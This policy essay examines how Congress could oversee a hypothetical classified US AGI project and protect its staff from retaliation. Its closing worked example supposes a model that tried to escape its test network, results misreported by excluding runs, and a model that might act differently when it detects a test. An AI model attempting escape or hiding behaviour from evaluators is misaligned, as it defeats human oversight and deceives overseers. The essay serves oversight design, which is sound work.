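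**A special counsel** can bring charges and usually comes from outside the Justice Department. The attorney general decides whether to appoint one, can overrule the counsel's major decisions, and can remove the counsel for good cause. A special counsel helps when the attorney general wants an independent inquiry, but an attorney general who approved the interference probably won't appoint one.

**A legislative auditor**, such as GAO, does not answer to the president. It is well suited to checking clearance times or deciding whether an agency kept its promises about a network. But it depends on the agency for secret records and cannot bring criminal charges.

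**A court-appointed investigator** is the most independent of the four. From 1978 to 1999, with one gap, federal law let a panel of judges appoint a prosecutor at the attorney general's request. The Supreme Court upheld this law in 1988, but Congress let it expire after both parties had suffered from long investigations. The current Court has given presidents more control over executive officials, so it might not uphold a new version.

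Judges have more secure authority to investigate violations of their own orders. After the corruption case against Senator Ted Stevens collapsed in 2009 because prosecutors had hidden evidence, the judge appointed a lawyer, Henry Schuelke, to investigate the prosecutors. Schuelke found that some of the concealment was intentional, but he recommended against contempt charges because the judge had never issued a clear order to hand over the evidence.

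A new oversight body could have the surveillance court or another judge approve its network terms as a binding order. An agency that searched the committee's drive would then be violating a court order as well as an exchange of letters. Congress would have to pass a law giving a court that job, and the government would object that judges should not supervise a dispute between the other two branches.

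The best arrangement would probably combine these investigators. The inspector general would preserve the evidence immediately, GAO would have a statutory right to see it, and a judge could appoint a lawyer if anyone violated an order. The same inquiry should be able to question committee staff, which the 2014 investigators could not do.

### Consequences that need no new vote

Most of these responses need a majority in Congress, which the president's party often has. An automatic consequence would instead take effect unless somebody acted to stop it. For example, a secret program's funding could lapse every six months unless the committee certified that it had been given free access to staff, records and premises.

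Written that way, the rule would probably be unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber cancel an executive decision. It held that Congress can change people's legal rights or duties only by passing a bill and sending it to the president. A committee that could shut down a program by withholding a certificate would bypass that process. Giving the decision to GAO would conflict with *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), in which the Court said that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law.

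Congress could instead fund the program for only six months at a time. Each chamber's rules could bar a vote on the next installment until the committee had reported on its access. The funding would then expire under a law the president had signed, and the committee's report would affect only whether Congress renewed the funding. But a chamber can waive its own rules, and the exemption for stopgap bills suggests it would.

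The program's director could also make the certification, with the inspector general's agreement. That avoids the problem in *Chadha*, but the executive would be vouching for itself. If the director lied or the agency spent lapsed funds, the Justice Department would again decide whether to prosecute.

There are serious practical objections too. A sudden lapse could leave informants without pay or dangerous equipment without guards. Congress would probably give in the first time, and the agency would expect it to. The committee might also withhold its certificate to win an unrelated dispute.

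A smaller penalty aimed at the program's leaders would be a more believable threat. Suppose the director's office spends $40 million a year, and a tenth of that becomes available only after certification. A refusal would cost the office $4 million for travel, conferences and new hires, while the program's guards and engineers kept working. Congress tried something similar in the 2026 defense bill, which, according to Fox News, included a provision withholding a quarter of the travel money for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until he gave lawmakers unedited footage of the boat strikes.

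Other consequences cost nothing and raise fewer constitutional problems. If the security office confirmed that an agency had broken the rules, the agency would have to preserve its logs, and any aide under review would keep access unless a judge found an urgent danger. Senate rules could require the committee to vote within five days on publishing an account of what happened, so a chair who wanted to protect the agency could vote against publication but could not prevent the vote.

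## Applying the safeguards to a classified AGI project

### What the US government was running in late 2026

By early December 2026 the US government had not announced a classified AGI project, and none of its publicly known AI programs amounted to one. But it was testing commercial models in secret, and President Trump had authorized much of what such a project would need.

The broadest authority comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on June 5 to speed up the use of AI by military and intelligence agencies. Under it, agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source models, but they may develop their own where a commercial one would not meet security or mission needs. Trump also ordered a classified annex and a plan for AI computing centers with "high security requirements", both due within 90 days. A government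 that wanted to build AGI in secret would need all of this, but so might one that only wanted to run purchased models on classified networks. Outsiders cannot read the annex, so they cannot tell which it describes.

The White House memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and makes agency heads responsible for preventing it, but it does not mention any report to Congress. An agency head who keeps using a company that has repeatedly broken the policy must tell two of the president's assistants in writing. Officials must also send new testing methods to the White House for review before publishing them.

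The White House's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three departments 60 days to set up the classified tests of companies' models. The departments met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later in August, the National Security Agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

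On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI. He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). The Force coordinates policy and will not function as a research laboratory (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). At its first meeting, on October 15, it adopted its charter and commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The Force was established for 120 days, which would end on February 12, 2027, according to a White House account cited in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

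Clayton's combination of jobs would matter more to an oversight committee than the Force's short life. As Director of National Intelligence, he sets clearance policy for the whole government, and his office decides when agencies may share the name of a legislator caught up in surveillance. He now also leads the Force, which aims to keep America ahead in AI. If the Force or its successor directed a secret project, overseers who annoyed the people running it would depend on the project's leader for protection. The project's charter should therefore give those decisions to someone with no role in the project.

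### Which committees would watch it

The intelligence committees oversee Clayton's office and the National Security Agency, while the armed services committees oversee the Pentagon. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and would also apply AI to national security under Trump's memorandum, answers to other committees. If a project were spread across these agencies, officials could tell each committee only about the part it oversees.

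The Force is harder to oversee than any of its members' departments. It will send its report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Presidents often refuse to let White House advisers testify. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked congressional authorization. UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force* cites a Politico report that several influential Republican senators had not heard about the plan before Trump announced it.

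Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, and their subpoena power, from January 3, 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the AI inquiries that members have promised. In one entry, Representative Jim Himes, the House committee's senior Democrat, complains that its Republican chairman kept the committee out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive about advanced chips that reached China. Himes says the committee will pursue the subject in 2027. The new majority can schedule hearings and demand documents, but the executive will still decide who gets a clearance and whom to prosecute.

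### What monitoring software can find

The CIA recorded nearly everything that Senate staff did on RDINet, but it learned little from the recordings until someone reviewed them. AI makes reviewing recordings much less work, although this makes less difference for a small committee than one might expect.

A hostile agency could read everything a small committee staff writes without using AI. If 15 employees each write 5,000 words of notes, emails and searches a day, one analyst reading 250 words a minute could finish all 75,000 words in five hours.

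Officials could use AI to identify employees who might talk to the committee before any of them contacts Congress. If a project employs 3,000 people who each write 2,000 words of email and chat a day, reading each day's 6 million words would take 50 analysts working eight-hour shifts. An AI model could do it for $30, at an assumed price of $5 per million words. An official could ask the model which employees seemed worried about a particular safety test and receive a list of the committee's likely sources.

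An official could ask monitoring software to identify actual or likely sources without mentioning Congress, so software that locks away mail to the committee would not stop the request. A charter could forbid such requests and require the project to keep a record of every instruction to the monitoring software and its answer. The committee's technician would hold the fingerprints of those records, as on the shared network, so nobody could later delete one unnoticed. The project could still search for spies, but an official could disguise a search for sources as a search for disgruntled employees, and an inspector would have to judge the motive afterwards.

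Automation also removes witnesses. The CIA's 2014 search involved many people, whom the inspector general could question separately. One official with an AI agent could do the same work without other people. The agent's saved instructions might be better evidence than a technician's memory, but only if the official could not erase them.

### Questioning the project's own model

Overseers of an AI project will want to question the model it built. They may also want to use the model to review thousands of pages of test results, especially if it does this better than anything on the market. But a prompt reveals more than a keyword search. An aide who types "Compare the excluded runs in the March escape test with the published total" tells the project what the committee suspects and which record it is checking.

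The answer may be unreliable too. The project could instruct the model to leave out certain subjects, or train it to describe the project favorably. It might also cause omissions without bad intent, for example by blocking access to a compartment the aide isn't cleared for. The committee should do its reading with another company's model, on the committee's own computers, and use the project's model only to test it.

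Running that test privately is difficult. A committee could ask for a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The project would object that anyone who stole the weights would have the model. Theft is a real danger. Former officials told the House committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

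A compromise would leave the weights in the project's building, on a machine that only technicians from both sides together can unlock. Before a test, the technicians would calculate the fingerprint of the weights and compare it with the one in the project's test report. A match would show that the committee was testing the same weights that the project had tested. The fingerprint would not cover the hidden instructions and filters that the project uses with them, so the technicians would have to record those separately.

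The committee can also hide which test interests it by running a standard set of 500 every quarter. Project officials then cannot tell that committee staff care only about test 314. This uses more computing time and works only for questions that someone thought of in advance. A follow-up question about test 314 would reveal the staff's interest, so they should bundle follow-ups with similar questions about other tests.

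### Finding independent experts

A committee that wants an AI specialist will often have to choose among people who have worked for the companies it needs to examine, and who may still own shares in them or hope to return. Trump's memorandum increases the competition for specialists by telling agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to attract AI talent and to set up a reserve of outside experts. An academic in that reserve may hesitate to criticize a program that could soon be a client.

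The Commerce Department has a small center that tests AI models, but a committee can't count on it for independent advice. It has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned, and its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing its safety findings. Being closer to the president would not make the center independent of him, though supporters of the new arrangement may be right that it could bring more money and influence.

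The committee could partly solve this problem by using uncleared experts for work that involves no secrets. University researchers could design tests and explain in public what a bad result would look like, and the committee's cleared staff could run those tests on the secret model. The committee would still need someone on its cleared staff who could recognize a badly run test. It should hire at least two such people, who don't come from the same laboratory, and require them to sell their shares.

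### How far models advance during a clearance

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimated in February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months for cyber tasks, down from its earlier estimate of eight months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the doubling time at roughly four months (*When AI builds itself*, 2026). From 2019 to 2025, the length doubled more slowly, about every seven months.

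If the length doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days. The next table applies that formula to the waits a committee might face when it replaces a specialist, counting four months as 122 days and seven months as 213.

| What the committee waits for | Days | Growth if length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clearance at the agencies' old goal | 114 | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
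| A clearance at the 2019 average | 172 | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| Recruitment, clearance and read-in | 246 | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| A lost appeal, then a replacement | 426 | 11 times | 4 times |

Suppose that when the specialist leaves, the project's model can complete tasks that take a person eight hours. At the faster rate, the project's model can complete 32-hour tasks by the time a replacement arrives 246 days later. A committee that had judged the safeguards adequate for the earlier model would know little about whether they were adequate for the later one.

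The calculation is rough, partly because the clearance times are old. METR, the nonprofit that developed the measure, also warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure models that score above 16 hours. A specialist waiting for a clearance can still read public research, so their knowledge does not lose half its value every four months. But the committee loses the chance to see what the secret model does while the project could still change course.

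The committee should have specialists cleared before it needs them. It could keep three cleared specialists for two full-time posts, with the third working mostly on unclassified subjects. Access to a project should also extend automatically to its later models. If the project put a new model in a new compartment every four months, and each read-in took 14 days, a specialist would be locked out of the newest model for more than a tenth of the time.

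### What published proposals would do for overseers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a more extreme danger. It argues that a small group could use AI to seize power because it would no longer need the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. Leaders might make AI systems openly loyal to themselves, someone might build in a secret loyalty, or a few people might have sole access to the most powerful systems. The paper recommends rules against AI assisting a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, wider access to advanced capabilities, and more technical experts for both the executive and the legislature. It also recommends against a single centralized project unless one is needed to reduce other risks.

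More experts would help a committee that lacks skill, but the recommendation assumes that the experts can get and keep access. A project's director could follow it by admitting ten legislative experts and then suspend the one who found a problem. The audits have the same weakness if the project clears the auditors. The proposal to share capabilities is more useful, because a committee with its own strong model relies less on the project's model.

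Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, begins with secrecy in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The title refers to AI systems that are hard to understand, used inside national security agencies that outsiders can't see into. She has suggested that Congress regulate the riskiest national security uses of AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, which requires the president's written approval and notice to the intelligence committees.

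Deeks's proposed law would make it harder for a president to deny knowing about a project, and it would tell some legislators that the project existed. But the president could still limit notice to the Gang of Eight in some cases, and those members could not check a safety test without cleared staff. The proposal does more to inform Congress than to protect it from retaliation. It would work best alongside a rule that automatically gives named committee specialists access to a project when legislators are notified of it.

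A third proposal is to design AI agents that refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, argues that developers should do this, particularly for agents that do government work. Human officials can refuse or report an illegal order, and replacing them with obedient agents would remove that check.

This could protect overseers directly, since an agent might refuse to search a committee's files. But the CIA's Accountability Board concluded that the agency's 2014 search had broken neither of the laws the Board considered, so an agent that followed the Board's reading would have carried out the order. Refusal is useful only where the law is clear, and an agent that refuses too readily could also block a legitimate search for a spy. A safer design would keep the committee's records locked until both keyholders approved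 digitally, whatever the agent or its user thought the law allowed.

The government's own proposal is the voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Those measures could catch a careless company. They would do much less if the government ran or directed the project, because an outside auditor would need clearances from the government it was auditing. The Force is also developing a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and other incidents (CNA). A charter should require that those warnings also go to the committee at the same time.

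The bills by Representative Min and by Senators Warner and Collins come closest to protecting overseers, but they deal only with clearances.

### A misreported safety test

Suppose Congress has created a special committee of 10 members and 15 staff to oversee a classified AGI project. Six of the members belong to the president's party. The project reports that its newest model tried to leave its test network in 2 of 378 valid runs, or about 0.5 percent. A committee specialist opens the underlying records and finds 22 other runs that the project excluded as equipment failures. The model had tried to leave in 18 of them. The correct total is 20 of 400 runs, or 5 percent.

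The error may be innocent. The model's attempts could have crashed the test equipment, and an engineer following the rules would have thrown those runs out. But the project has told Congress that a dangerous behavior is ten times rarer than it is, and its director has a reason not to disclose the true figure. When the chair and vice chair ask for an explanation, the project responds by taking four actions against the committee's staff over the next nine days.

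### The project suspends the specialist's access

Under present rules, the project can cut off the specialist's access without revoking the clearance. Obama's classification order leaves need-to-know decisions to the executive branch, so a manager can decide that the specialist no longer needs to know and remove the name from the program's access list. If the agency revokes the clearance instead, it can cite *Egan*, and the due process statute mentions only executive employees. The committee can protest or subpoena the official responsible. A subpoena would take six votes, so the four members of the other party would need two from the president's party. Replacing the specialist could take most of a year.

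**A protective charter** would cover every way of shutting someone out:

No agency may suspend an overseer's clearance, program access or entry to the reading room until the panel rules. If the agency head certifies an urgent danger, the agency may suspend access at once, but it must show the chair and vice chair its evidence within two days. The panel must rule within ten days after that.

The specialist would normally keep working. If the director claimed an emergency, the committee would lose 12 days instead of 246, and in those 12 days the task length in the earlier calculation would grow by about 7 percent. The director could use the emergency power repeatedly, so the charter should bar a second certification based on the same facts, though this would do little to stop an official who invents new facts and documents them well. The government might also ignore the panel and argue that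 the Constitution gives the president the last word on access, in which case the specialist would still be denied access despite a favorable ruling.

### The project asks all 15 staff to take polygraphs

Under present rules, the committee may not ask its staff to take a polygraph test, but an exemption in the Congressional Accountability Act's rules lets the project do so. An aide can refuse, and the project can then keep that aide out of the compartment. If all 15 aides take the test and are innocent, and the examiner uses the National Research Council's sensitive threshold, two or three will probably fail. There is a 93 percent chance that at least one will fail and give the project someone to suspect.

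**The charter** would forbid the request:

> An agency may not ask an overseer to take a polygraph or hold a refusal against them. However, if the committee has accepted testing for a compartment, the agency may test an overseer only before first access, on the same terms as its own officials and with no waivers.

The second sentence is the weak part because an AGI project would be an obvious candidate for the exception. If the project tested its own people and the committee agreed, new specialists would have to take the test. Limiting the test to first access prevents the project from using it against aides who already have access during a dispute, but the project could still use it to raise doubts about a replacement who arrives in the middle of one. An unexplained result should therefore go only to the chamber's security office and not delay the aide's access.

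Some aides may also volunteer to clear their names, and each one who does makes the others look more suspicious. The committee's leaders should refuse on behalf of the entire staff, which the 2002 chairmen did not do.

### The project reads the query logs

Under present rules, the outcome depends largely on who owns the computer. If the specialist used a project terminal and clicked through a warning about monitoring, the project will argue that the specialist consented. The CIA's Accountability Board accepted that argument for monitoring but not for reading work product. The committee could invoke the Speech or Debate Clause, but *Gravel* left open whether the clause protects logs. By the time a court ruled, the project would know which runs the specialist had compared and what the committee was likely to ask next.

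**The charter** would put the specialist on the committee's own terminal, lock the detailed records and control any search of them:

Nobody may examine an overseer's queries, in person or with software, unless both keyholders approve a search for a named incident, document and period. Nobody may use software to infer the subject of an inquiry from other records.

The project might allege that the excluded runs belonged to a compartment the specialist was not cleared for. Because that allegation concerns a specific incident, the keyholders might fairly allow a search for who opened those files. They should still refuse to release the other questions the specialist asked the model.

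Even so, the project would learn some of what it wanted to know. Its security staff can see when people log in and how much they copy, and an AI tool could match a large download to the only test with records that size. The charter forbids that inference, but nobody can stop a manager from making it privately. Copying every test's records to the committee's vault at the start would hide more than the prohibition does.

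### The project files a crimes report

Under present rules, an intelligence agency that suspects the specialist of opening restricted files must report the possible crime to the Justice Department. It does not have to tell the committee, and the notice requirement in the Senate's pending intelligence bill would not change that.

The report would reach a department that reorganized its AI work in late 2026. On November 5 it announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to serve as its main contact with Clayton's Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force's purposes include protecting American AI from misuse and supporting innovation. When it asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges. Such coordination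 is sensible for theft or fraud, but here it could put an accusation against a committee's specialist before officials who work closely with the leaders of the project the specialist had criticized.

**The charter** would separate the accusation from the people under scrutiny:

An agency that reports an overseer for a possible crime must give the chair and vice chair a copy of the report the same day, unless a judge approves a delay. Nobody whose conduct the overseer was examining may help prepare the report. The Justice Department may not share the case with the project or its supervisors, except to obtain evidence. A report alone does not affect the overseer's access.

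The agency would have to include the facts that weaken its case, such as a delivery receipt for the files the specialist opened. Career prosecutors would decide whether to investigate, and a judge would have to approve any demand for the specialist's phone or email records.

The charter cannot prevent a prosecution that the attorney general is determined to bring, and it should not protect a specialist who has sold the records to China. A federal investigation would also keep much of its deterrent effect, because a specialist facing one will need a lawyer and may stop working on the test even though the charter allows it. The committee should pay the specialist's legal costs until a court finds wrongdoing, and assign a second specialist to the same records from the first day.

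### Repeating the disputed test

All four moves shift the argument from the model's behavior to the specialist's. The committee needs a way to settle the original question while the other disputes continue:

> If four members dispute a safety result, the project must preserve the model, its instructions and all test records. A team with no stake in the project must repeat the test within 30 days, with a committee employee present.

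A threshold of four lets the minority act without votes from the president's party. The new test would not need to be large. In 400 new runs, ten or more attempts would occur less than 0.01 percent of the time if the true rate is 0.5 percent, and more than 99 percent of the time if it is 5 percent. The team, perhaps from a national laboratory that does no work for the project, could get a clear answer without deciding whether anyone lied.

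A retest could still mislead the committee if something in the setup revealed that it was a test and changed the model's behavior. The project might also have retrained the model in the meantime, perhaps legitimately, to fix the problem. The fingerprint in the original report would reveal the change, but the committee could not retest the old model unless the project had kept a copy. If the project has not kept one, the charter should require the director to accept the committee's figure as correct when next certifying the project for funding.
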